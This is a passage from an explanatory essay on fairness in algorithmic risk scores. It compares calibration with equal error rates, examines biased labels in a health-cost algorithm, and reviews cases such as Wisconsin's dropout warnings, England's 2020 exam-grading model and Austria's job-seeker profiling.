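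The same framework gives a reason to depart from a single threshold when resources are short. If a health service can scan everyone above the best threshold, each group can have the policy that suits it best. If it can scan only 3% of people for lung cancer, more scans for one group mean fewer for another. Under this limit, the benefit to the whole population differed by only 0.8 per 10,000 between the policies worth considering, but the benefit to the most deprived fifth differed by 4.2 per 10,000. The service could therefore give priority to the most deprived people with very little loss of overall benefit.

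### The reply from those who favour equal error rates

Calibration can hide discrimination, as Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves explain. They imagine a bank that bases its risk scores only on an applicant's neighbourhood. If Black and white people in the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race. But the bank can turn down Black applicants with good incomes and credit histories because they live in areas where defaults are common. This resembles redlining, which is illegal in American banking.

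Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues give a numerical example. Suppose 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. An official who wants to spare white defendants sorts Black defendants by their records into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only Black people. Comparing false positive rates would reveal the difference. A multicalibration check could too, if it included groups such as white defendants with many prior arrests.

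The records may also be wrong, and checking calibration against the same records will not reveal the errors. Chouldechova raises this problem with COMPAS, because the data show who was caught and not who reoffended. She cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. But biased records distort error rates too, so the problem gives reason to distrust both kinds of check. It supports equal error rates mainly because it casts doubt on whether the base rates really differ.

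The moral argument that honest people in group A should not alone bear the burden of other people's fraud doesn't depend on bad records. People who are wrongly flagged also don't always have worse records of their own. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black people as for white people. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

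Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different thresholds could be right if a wrongful detention does more social harm in one group than in another, or if decisions affect people other than the defendant. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a false alarm does the same amount of harm in a group that already has many of them. If it does, a single threshold follows from their argument. If each further false alarm adds to a harm that the whole group feels, such as distrust of the benefit office, the threshold for that group should be higher.

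### How large the conflict is in practice

In criminal justice, equalizing error rates across racial groups can do considerable harm. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues compared rules that would each detain 30% of 3,377 defendants in Broward County. Among defendants who would not commit a violent crime, a single risk threshold would have detained 32% of those who were Black and 14% of those who were white. Equalizing those rates would have increased violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%, and 14% of the people detained would have been low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would release. Demographic parity, which requires detaining the same share of each racial group, would have increased violent crime by an estimated 9%.

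Corbett-Davies and Goel later calculated that equalizing false positive rates would change a single risk threshold of 25% to 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. A court would then detain some white defendants at a risk of 18% and release some Black defendants at a risk of 30%. They argue that this harms both groups, because white defendants face too strict a threshold, and Black communities suffer more crime if the defendants released under the looser one mostly harm people near them.

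Studies that measure how fairness constraints affect overall accuracy often find a small loss. In *FAIRPLAI* (2025), the constraints changed accuracy by at most 6 percentage points across five datasets. In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026), a penalty during training reduced a gap in error rates on COMPAS data from 24.2 to 13.0 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.8%.

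Setting a separate threshold for each group can also widen the gap it is meant to close. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested such thresholds in eight evaluations, including health care and education. Where flag rates had differed by more than 20 points, the thresholds narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases. Where they had differed by less than 5 points, the thresholds widened it in 3 of 4. These are too few cases for a firm rule, but they suggest not adding group thresholds when flag rates are already nearly equal.

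Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of what is lost by equalizing error rates. In the invented example, equalizing false positive rates by flagging fewer people in A lowers accuracy by only 2.2 points, from 84% to 81.8%. But the office misses 133 more frauds, while sparing 89 honest people an investigation. How serious this loss is depends on how much worse a missed fraud is than a needless investigation.

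A trade-off is unavoidable only if nobody can improve the predictions for the group with the worst ones. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites earlier work in which researchers improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or correcting for bias in the data they had.

The largest test in hospitals found a similar result. In their study of readmission models, Wang and colleagues used 10.6 million discharges from Maryland and Florida. One of the models came from the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency, and they tried it first as published and then after retraining it on local records:

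| Measure | Maryland, as published | Maryland, retrained | Florida, as published | Florida, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Patients wrongly classified | 44% | 32% | 37% | 32% |
| Racial gap in false negative rates | 10 points | 5 points | 18 points | 13 points |
| Racial gap in false positive rates | 11 points | 4 points | 13 points | 8 points |

Retraining improved the ranking of patients and narrowed both racial gaps, without any fairness constraint. Most of the income gaps narrowed too. The study doesn't show whether calibration also improved. Its calibration measure, the Brier score, equals the share of patients wrongly classified, so it seems to have been calculated from the flags and not the predicted risks.

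LACE, a points score for hospital readmission risk, shows the same pattern as COMPAS. In Maryland, about a quarter of its flags were correct for both Black and white patients, but its false positive rate was 16% for Black patients and 11% for white patients. The difference in readmission rates, 12.8% for Black patients and 11.1% for white patients, explains only part of this gap. If precision and false negative rates were equal for both groups, Chouldechova's identity would give a false positive rate of about 13% for Black patients. Most of the remaining difference arises because LACE flagged 37% of readmissions among Black patients, compared with 28% among white patients.

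The gaps generally shrank in hospitals with a larger share of Black patients, especially in Maryland hospitals where more than half the patients were Black. In Maryland hospitals where more than 70% were Black, Black and white patients had similar readmission rates, and the conflict disappears when these base rates are equal. Wang and colleagues warn against taking the smaller gaps as a sign of better care, because readmission rates in those hospitals were higher than average for both groups.

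## The view that the wrong thing is being predicted: cost, need and other labels

People who want calibrated scores and people who want equal error rates both check a tool against the recorded label. If the label measures the wrong thing, a tool can pass all their tests and still send help to the wrong people. Some researchers think most serious bias starts with the choice of what to predict.

Suppose a hospital wants to give extra care to everyone who needs it. In each of two groups of 1,000 people, 200 need it. In group A, all 200 have high medical bills. In group B, only 100 of them do, because the other 100 rarely see a doctor. Nobody else in either group has high bills. A model that perfectly predicts who will have high bills flags 200 people in A and 100 in B. Judged against the bills, it makes no mistakes, so it is calibrated and meets equalized odds. But it misses half of the people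 in B who need extra care.

Adjusting the model afterwards can't fully repair this. The hospital could flag another 100 people in B to make the flag rates equal. But if the scores don't separate sick people with low bills from healthy people, it has to pick them at random from the remaining 900, and it finds only about 11 of the 100 it missed. (A real score usually contains some information about illness, so a lower threshold would do better than that.)

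In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that use such tools, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) distinguish models that predict the wrong target from models that predict the right target poorly for some groups. They consider the wrong target "far more common". They base this on their work with dozens of health-care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators, which is useful experience but not a survey of the tools in use. The best evidence for their view is one case that has been studied very thoroughly.

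### An algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose candidates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital. They had the algorithm's inputs and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, along with the patients' later health and costs.

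The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims. The claims data included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

Cost was a convenient label. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost data is available in many datasets and needs no cleaning. Cost also seemed a reasonable choice, because sick people usually cost more and the programme was partly meant to save money.

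The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Test results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

Black and white patients with the same score, however, had almost the same costs. At the median score, costs in the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore calibrated by race as a predictor of cost.

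Both findings can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less of the money spent on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest discrimination, obstacles such as transport and childcare, and distrust between patients and doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients with Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

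Whatever the reasons, an accurate prediction of cost had to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

### What a different label changes

Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the hospital selected automatically. To estimate the effect of the bias, the researchers replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, and continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

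That figure comes from a simulation, and no retrained model achieved it. The swaps relied on patients' actual illnesses in the year the algorithm was trying to predict, which a working model can't know in advance. For a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label and none with race as an input. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

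| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, but that may not matter much even to a hospital that wants to save money. Care-management programmes mainly prevent emergencies, and the model trained on chronic conditions found nearly as much avoidable cost as the one trained on total cost. A hospital that cared only about avoidable cost would do best to predict it directly, and would still select about 50% more Black patients than if it predicted total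 cost.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random among those with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score.

### How the developer responded

After the researchers finished their analysis, they contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own records. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a label that combined health with cost, without changing the rest of the model. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

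The company was more defensive in public. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum division sells the algorithm, Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the company replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, as the study had shown, but the regulators objected that hospitals were using predicted cost to decide who needed care.

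Obermeyer later told TIME that his team had worked with some of the companies behind such algorithms and "undid a lot of that bias". He discussed the industry's progress again in June 2026 on *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a podcast episode from KFF, a US health-policy organisation. The 84% reduction, though, comes from an experiment that the company ran before changing its product, so it doesn't show how much bias remains in the algorithms that hospitals use now.

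### How to test a label

To find a biased label, someone first has to decide what the score should have measured. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues set out roughly these steps:

1. Find out exactly what the model predicts. In their example, the staff who use a "risk engine" can say only that it predicts risk, and the auditor learns from the developer's promotional material that it predicts next year's costs.
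2. Ask what decision the score informs, and write down what the person making it would ideally know. For a care-management programme, that is which patients have health needs that extra help could reduce.
3. Find a measure closer to that ideal in the available data, such as the number of chronic conditions that flare up during the year.
4. Compare the groups on that measure at equal scores. If one group is consistently sicker at the same score, the label is probably biased.
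5. Retrain the model on the better measure. If no such measure exists, collect one, and stop using the tool if that fails too.

The fourth step is a calibration check with a different outcome:

average need among people in group A with score s = average need among people in group B with score s

To run the test, an auditor needs only the scores, each person's group and the better measure. Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it* points out that nobody has to open the model or reveal a trade secret. A hospital that bought its software can therefore run the test even if it can't retrain the model. Gulamali and colleagues also chose chronic conditions as the measure when they used AEquity.

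Adebamowo and colleagues want this kind of question settled before a project begins. They propose ten prompts that ethics committees and journal reviewers could use to ask researchers to justify their targets and labels. A full review would follow only when a study makes certain claims, for example about equity or clinical use.

### When more information makes decisions worse

An institution that cannot replace a poor label can still choose the model's inputs. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove that adding inputs can make predictions worse when the label is biased. Developers usually include all the data they have, reasoning that useful facts improve the predictions and useless ones do no harm.

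Suppose a group of patients all have the same diagnoses and each need care worth $12,000 a year. Half live near a clinic, and their care costs $12,000 each. The other half live far away, and their care costs $8,000 each. A model that uses only the diagnoses predicts $10,000 for everyone. A model that also uses distance predicts $12,000 for patients near the clinic and $8,000 for those far away. This second model predicts cost more accurately but need less accurately, because it ranks the patients who live far away below others who need just as much care.

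Among people who are alike on the other inputs, the effect of adding a new one is:

change in average squared error = variance of the new predictions − 2 × their covariance with the true outcome

The covariance measures how much the new predictions rise and fall with true need, and here it is zero because everyone needs the same amount. The new predictions lie $2,000 above or below $10,000, so their variance is 4 million. The average squared error against need therefore doubles, from 4 million to 8 million. Knowing the distance would reduce the error only if patients near the clinic needed more care than the others by over $2,000 (half the difference in cost).

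The practical rule is to leave out an input if, once the other inputs are known, it is linked to the label but not to the true outcome, or is linked to the two in opposite directions. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain this with arrests. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. If the area has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences there lead to the same record. They are also more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood as an input therefore improves a prediction of arrest but worsens a prediction of crime.

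They tested the idea on a synthetic version of the health-cost data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. Both of their models predicted cost. One used 150 inputs, including past costs, age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients, and more Black patients, however many places the programme had.

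The experiment removed past costs and personal characteristics together, so it can't show which of them caused the harm. The commercial algorithm never used race. The experiment suggests that a hospital could reduce the harm from a cost label just by withholding some inputs, if it could retrain the model.

The rule is harder to apply when nobody has recorded the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also used 25,918 felony cases from a large US county, where they knew about later arrests but not later crimes, so they had to simulate the crimes under different assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again than others with the same age and arrest record, but did harm if they were sufficiently more likely to offend again. They could not tell from the data which assumption was right. If a label differs from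 the truth only by random errors, adding inputs generally does help.

### The same error in schools

School discipline records resemble arrest records, because they depend on what pupils do and on how closely adults watch them. Suppose two pupils each have three recorded incidents, but one pupil's school writes up nearly every disruption and the other's writes up few. The first pupil has probably behaved better. A model trained to predict future recorded incidents would still give that pupil a higher score if it knew which school each attended. A district that used the scores to offer counselling to pupils with serious difficulties would then choose the wrong pupil.

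Grades raise a similar problem when a school uses them as a measure of ability. A pupil who has a job every evening may get lower marks than she is capable of, so a model that accurately predicts her next grades can underestimate how well she would do in an advanced class with some support. Results from the advanced class would be a better label, but the school has them only for pupils it has already admitted. This reasoning shows the likely direction of the error but not its size in any real school.

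The Ontario college's early-warning system has a more obvious mismatch, because its label treats students who transfer the same as those who fail. To test the label, the college could follow up a sample of students who left, record which of them an adviser might have helped, and compare domestic and international students who had the same scores.

### When a better label is hard to find

Obermeyer and colleagues used diagnoses to measure need, but diagnoses also depend on access to doctors. If Black patients are more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses, counting diagnoses underestimates their needs too. The true gap in health at equal scores would then be even wider than the one measured, which would strengthen the case against using cost as the label. Undiagnosed illness is a more serious objection to using diagnoses as the label instead, because a model trained on them would still give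 low scores to people who are ill but rarely see a doctor.

Laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement, and they supported the same conclusion in the study. But a hospital has them only for people it has tested. A questionnaire given to every patient, like the one for postpartum depression in Los Angeles, avoids that problem, though its results still depend on how people describe their symptoms.

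Better labels can also be expensive or slow to arrive. A college has to wait years to learn who graduates, and a welfare office can't investigate every claim thoroughly. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample of cases. The sample may be too small to train a model but large enough to compare labels or decide which inputs to leave out, although small samples can reveal only large biases.

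Even a perfectly recorded outcome can be the wrong thing to predict. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors treated them aggressively, so the model rated them as low-risk. A hospital that used those scores to allocate beds would have given them low priority. The doctors needed to know who would die without special treatment, and death records can't show that directly for patients who received it. Obermeyer and colleagues considered the same problem, since the care programme they studied might have improved the health of the people it enrolled. They ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

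There may also be no single correct label. Total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions are defensible ways to decide who should get extra care, and each would select different people. None of them directly measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme, which is separate from how ill the patient is. The test can show that a label understates one group's needs only after someone has decided which needs the programme is meant to meet.

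## The view that some decisions should not be scored

Even with a better label, an institution still ranks people by a prediction. Some researchers, and some of the people the tools score, think institutions shouldn't make certain decisions this way, however carefully developers correct the model.

### The case for leaving people unscored

Much of a person's life is hard to predict, even with excellent data. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, followed up a contest in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict the lives of American children born around 2000. The researchers could use 12,942 facts collected by age 9 to predict school grades at age 15. The best model had an R² of 0.19, where 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 is perfect.

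Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They divide a model's error into two parts. Learning error is the gap between a prediction and the true average for people with the same recorded facts, and more data or a better method can reduce it. Irreducible error is the variation among people whose recorded facts are identical, which no method can reduce without different facts. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy they call Charles, who reported 1.75. That term he had been attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother stopped this and his grades recovered. No survey at age 9 could have recorded that, and the interviews did not identify a few missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

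A score describes other people with similar records, and none of the remedies for bias changes that. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains that a student with a score of 60 resembles earlier students, 60% of whom graduated on time.

Even a perfect prediction may not show what help to give. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) proves this in a simple model. Suppose a quarter of a college's students are short of money and a quarter are, independently, behind in maths, and either problem makes a student leave. Of every 100 students, 44 will leave. If the college knew exactly who they were and tutored them all in maths, it would keep only 19 of them, because the other 25 are short of money. Asking students about their jobs and giving them a short maths test would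 be more useful than the prediction. The exception is when only one kind of help can make the difference.

People who depend on public services often find it hard to challenge a mistake. In Amsterdam's welfare pilot, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), applicants often got neither a clear reason why they were under suspicion nor an effective way to contest it. The tools also cost money to buy, run and maintain. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* suggests that an institution might achieve more by providing more help than by refining how it chooses who gets it.

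### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. It estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, using more than 40 facts such as test scores, absences, suspensions, race and family income, along with statistics about the school. The system added a margin of about 3 points to each score and labeled students high-risk if the result was still below the state's threshold of 78.5%. About 11% of students got this label each year, and the state recommended that schools attend to them first.

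*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the risk scores of about 215,000 students with whether they graduated on time. The scores clearly separated students by risk, with an AUC of 0.80, but just under 70% of the students labelled high-risk still graduated on time, compared with nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk.

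In The Markup's *We're Not Living a "Predicted" Life* (2023), two Black students from Wisconsin object that the label discourages struggling students and that White students get it much less often. Perdomo and colleagues found that among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White students had scores of about 35% and non-White students about 60%. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have helped White students before non-White students who were equally likely to drop out. Both problems can exist at once, because the system could label Black students more often and still underestimate their risk relative to White students' risk.

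To test whether the label helped, the researchers compared students just below and just above the threshold. A student at 78.4% after the margin got the high-risk label and one at 78.6% got a moderate-risk label, but the two were otherwise much alike, so a jump in graduation rates at the threshold would probably be an effect of the label. Among 1,888 students within a point of the threshold, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6.

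An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect or slight harm. The comparison leaves out the students at greatest risk, whose scores were far below the threshold. Perdomo and colleagues suspect that schools lacked the money and guidance to turn a warning into useful help. They also cite two randomised trials of similar systems, in 73 and 41 American schools, which found little effect beyond a small fall in chronic absence.

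The researchers then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the student's school and district, such as its size, budget and average test scores. Of the 11% of students with the lowest scores from each model, 61% graduated on time for the full model and 68% for the school-based model.

The school-based model did nearly as well because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income and race. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, and within a school, a student's race, sex and test scores are only weakly related to graduation. Perdomo and colleagues argue that a 7-point difference doesn't matter for allocating help. If tutoring raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 points, it does as much good for a student with a 68% chance as for one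 with a 61% chance.

A lot depends on that assumption. If tutoring prevents a fixed share of dropouts, using individual scores to choose students would prevent about a fifth more of them, because 39% of the students selected this way fail to graduate on time, compared with 32% under a school-based plan. A school-based plan also misses struggling students in good schools, but it can pay for smaller classes or better buildings, which cannot be allocated using individual scores. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this was a "much more actionable way" to raise graduation rates. The researchers warn against assuming that the result holds in places unlike Wisconsin, such as New York City.

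The state withdrew the scores on October 12, 2023. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) called this a pause in its letter to school districts while it explored tools that would meet schools' current needs, and told districts to use local data in the meantime.

### England's exam grades in 2020

When covid forced the UK to cancel school exams in 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to award grades. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved, and ranked their pupils in each subject. As Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains, the model then worked out how many of each grade a school should get:

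1. It started from the school's results in the subject in earlier years.
2. It adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous pupils had.
3. The exam boards gave out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

Suppose the model allowed a school two A grades in a class of 25, and the teacher thought five pupils deserved one. The top two would get an A and the third a B, however good her work was. A stronger year group could earn the school more As, but one exceptional pupil made little difference.

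Ofqual had a reason to overrule teachers, whose grades would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade at A-level, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools also graded more generously than others, which would have been unfair to pupils at the stricter ones.

The model lowered almost 40% of teachers' grades, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. Carr (2020), in *A-level results 2020*, reports that the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, to 48.6%, by 2 points at comprehensives, to 21.8%, and by only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further-education colleges. Class size is a likely reason for private schools' larger gain, because they tend to have smaller classes and the model gave more weight to teachers'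 generous grades for groups of fewer than 15 pupils. Relative to the previous year's share, though, private schools and comprehensives both gained about 10%, and the colleges gained least by either measure.

Before using the model, Ofqual tested whether it was less accurate for schools with more girls, more poor pupils or more pupils from ethnic minorities. It found very small effects and concluded that the model would not widen existing gaps. But these tests compared whole schools, and an able pupil at a school with weak past results could lose a grade without noticeably changing the averages.

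The model also had limited accuracy for individual students. In tests on 2019 results, it put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. A university offer can depend on a single grade, so a student could lose a place because of a one-grade error.

All four UK nations used models of this kind and withdrew the results after a public outcry. In England, students kept the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) agrees that gaps between groups did not widen. It attributes much of the anger to a belief that the models had disadvantaged poorer students, and notes that people had checked few individual results before release. The regulator also worries that public bodies will avoid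 useful models. England's education secretary promised that in 2021 the government would "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

### Austria's job-seeker model

Austria's public employment service began piloting a model in 2018 to decide which job seekers should get support such as training. The model estimated each person's chance of working for at least 90 days in the next seven months. People with a chance above 66% would get less support because they were expected to manage without it. The service would send people with very poor long-term prospects to outside providers, unless they were under 25, and concentrate its own programmes on everyone in between.

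Critics noticed that the main published version lowered the predicted chances of women and of people from outside the EU. Austria's data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020. The employment service won an appeal, and the authority then challenged that ruling in a higher court.

Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, rebuilt the version for young adults from its published formula and applied it to 678 job seekers under 25 in Vienna. It classified 67% of them correctly. A rule that offered support to everyone would have been right about as often, because about two thirds of the job seekers did not find work by the model's definition.

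Most of the model's errors were offers of support to people who found work anyway. It wrongly denied support to 7% of those who did not find work. This rate was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men, which implies that nearly everyone wrongly denied support was a woman. The main version lowered women's predicted chances of finding work, but the version for young adults raised them, which made young women less likely to get support.

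The remedies reduced this gap. Hardt and colleagues' equalized odds method, which sets separate thresholds for each group, cut it from 19 points to 4. But the overall share of people wrongly denied support rose from 7% to 11%, and accuracy fell to 64%. Judging from these figures, the rate of wrongful denial fell for women from about 19% to 14% and rose for men from almost nothing to about 10%. Retraining the model with a fairness constraint removed the gap, with a wrongful-denial rate of 13% and an accuracy of 66%.

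These results are very uncertain. The researchers tested the models on about 200 people, so a rate of 7% represents only about ten wrongful denials. The job seekers had also received whatever support caseworkers chose to give them, and nobody knows how they would have done without it. Still, none of the remedies made the model much more accurate than offering support to everyone. Achterhold and colleagues consider the model's accuracy too low for practical use, but think the remedies could help in designing a better system.

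### What benefit recipients say

The Max Planck Society describes three surveys in which German and French researchers asked more than 3,200 people in the US and UK about AI in benefit decisions. Participants chose whether to wait, for example eight weeks, for a human official's decision or get a faster one from an AI that was 5% to 30% more likely to reject a valid claim. Many people accepted a few more errors for a shorter wait, but benefit recipients were significantly less willing to do so than others.

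People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust the AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Recipients understood the other group's views better. A government that relies on general opinion polls could therefore misjudge how claimants will react. Telling participants that they could appeal to a human official raised trust only slightly.

The choices were hypothetical, and in most of them the AI made more mistakes, so reluctance to use it was partly a reasonable response to the question. But many of the British participants said they would prefer a human caseworker even if the AI were just as fast and accurate. They may have had reasons other than error rates, such as wanting to explain their circumstances to a person.

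### What happens without a score

An institution that abandons a score still has to decide who gets help, and the people or rules that replace it may also be biased. England's switch to teachers' grades did not end private schools' advantage. According to Schools Week's *Private schools got biggest top A-levels boost after grade U-turn* (2020), the share of grades that were A or A* rose by 16.6 percentage points at private schools, from 44% the year before. At state schools it rose by 12.7 points from 23%, which was a larger proportional gain. For A* grades alone, the Department for Education's *16 to 19 performance* puts the rise at about 11 points in independent schools and 6 in state-funded ones.

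Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate, calculated from past cases, that replacing judges' bail decisions with a model could reduce the number of people in jail before trial by 40% without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. New Jersey introduced a risk score for bail decisions in 2017, and pretrial detention fell by 67%, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that it is hard to separate the effect of such tools from that of wider reforms.

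Without a score, many offices would use priority rules. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes American rules for allocating housing vouchers, which mix health needs with a preference for local residents and old ideas about which poor people deserve help. A lottery would avoid such judgements, but it would give an urgent case no better chance than a mild one. A clinic with 50 places for 500 patients must turn most of them away, and a moderately accurate score could do less harm than the alternatives.

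A score is also easier to inspect than a person's judgement. Achterhold and colleagues could test the Austrian model on 678 people it had never scored because the employment service had published the model's formula. They could not have tested a caseworker's intuition on the same people ten years later. This advantage depends on access to the formula, however. The Austrian service released the details only after critics asked for them, and a vendor may refuse to release any.

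### What would settle a particular case

The strongest reason to keep a score would be evidence that people do better because of it. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the data and the advising together, so some of the gain might have come from extra advising alone. A more informative trial would give two groups of students the same total amount of advising, but use the score to choose who receives it in only one group.

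If nobody has run such a trial, the institution can at least check whether the score is more accurate than a simple rule. In Wisconsin the rule would be to help the schools with the most dropouts, and in Vienna it would be to support everyone. Hospital predictions cover hours or days instead of years, but they can also fail this kind of test. A widely used American model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of patients who had it while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

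The institution should also compare the score with its own staff on the same cases, as Amsterdam did in its welfare pilot. The comparison has to use an outcome that neither the score nor the staff determine. If a fraud model's score and an official's judgement of a claim differ, the official's decision can't show which was right, so someone else has to investigate the claim without knowing either. The score may do better for one type of decision and the staff for another, even in the same office.

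An appeal has to correct a mistake before the mistake does harm. England's regulators expected appeals to deal with wrong grades, but universities and employers were making decisions about students on the day the results came out. A benefit claimant may likewise win an appeal only after missing three months' rent. If an institution can't explain a flag to the person concerned and reverse it in time, it has good reason not to use the score to take something away, even if it uses the same score to offer help.

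## Whether a tool may use race or sex: medical evidence and law

Most remedies for a biased score require knowing each person's group. Reweighting requires this information for past records, and group thresholds require it for every new patient or claimant. People disagree about whether group membership should ever affect a decision, and the law may forbid a remedy that works well in theory.

The US government wants decisions to be blind to race. An executive order that President Trump signed in April 2025 promises to treat people as "individuals, not components of a particular race or group" (quoted in a Department of Justice rule, 2025). Many doctors who campaign against racial inequality also want race removed from medical formulas, but for a different reason. Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* that race is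 a social category and only a rough guide to ancestry or living conditions. A formula that relies on race can treat the effects of poverty as biological differences.

Supporters of group-aware tools reply that a blind tool can still treat groups differently, because other inputs reveal much of the same information. Without data on race, nobody can check whether a tool treats racial groups differently. A blind tool can also misjudge a whole group, as COMPAS did when it overestimated women's risk of reoffending.

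### Three uses of the same information

Part of the disagreement comes from treating several uses of race or sex as one. An institution can use them in these ways:

- **As an input.** The tool takes a person's race or sex into account when it calculates the score.
- **For auditing or training.** Auditors compare error rates between groups, or developers use the information to reweight records or add a constraint. The finished tool can still be blind.
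- **To set thresholds.** The score may be blind, but the institution applies a different threshold to each group.

Someone can consistently accept audits by race and reject thresholds by race. It is harder to separate inputs from thresholds, because using sex as an input can also change who is investigated. Suppose 100 women and 100 men have identical records, and 10 of the women and 30 of the men have the outcome. A tool that does not use sex gives all of them a score of 20%, so an institution that investigates everyone above 15% would investigate all 200. A tool that uses sex would give the women 10% and the men 30%, and the institution would investigate only the men.

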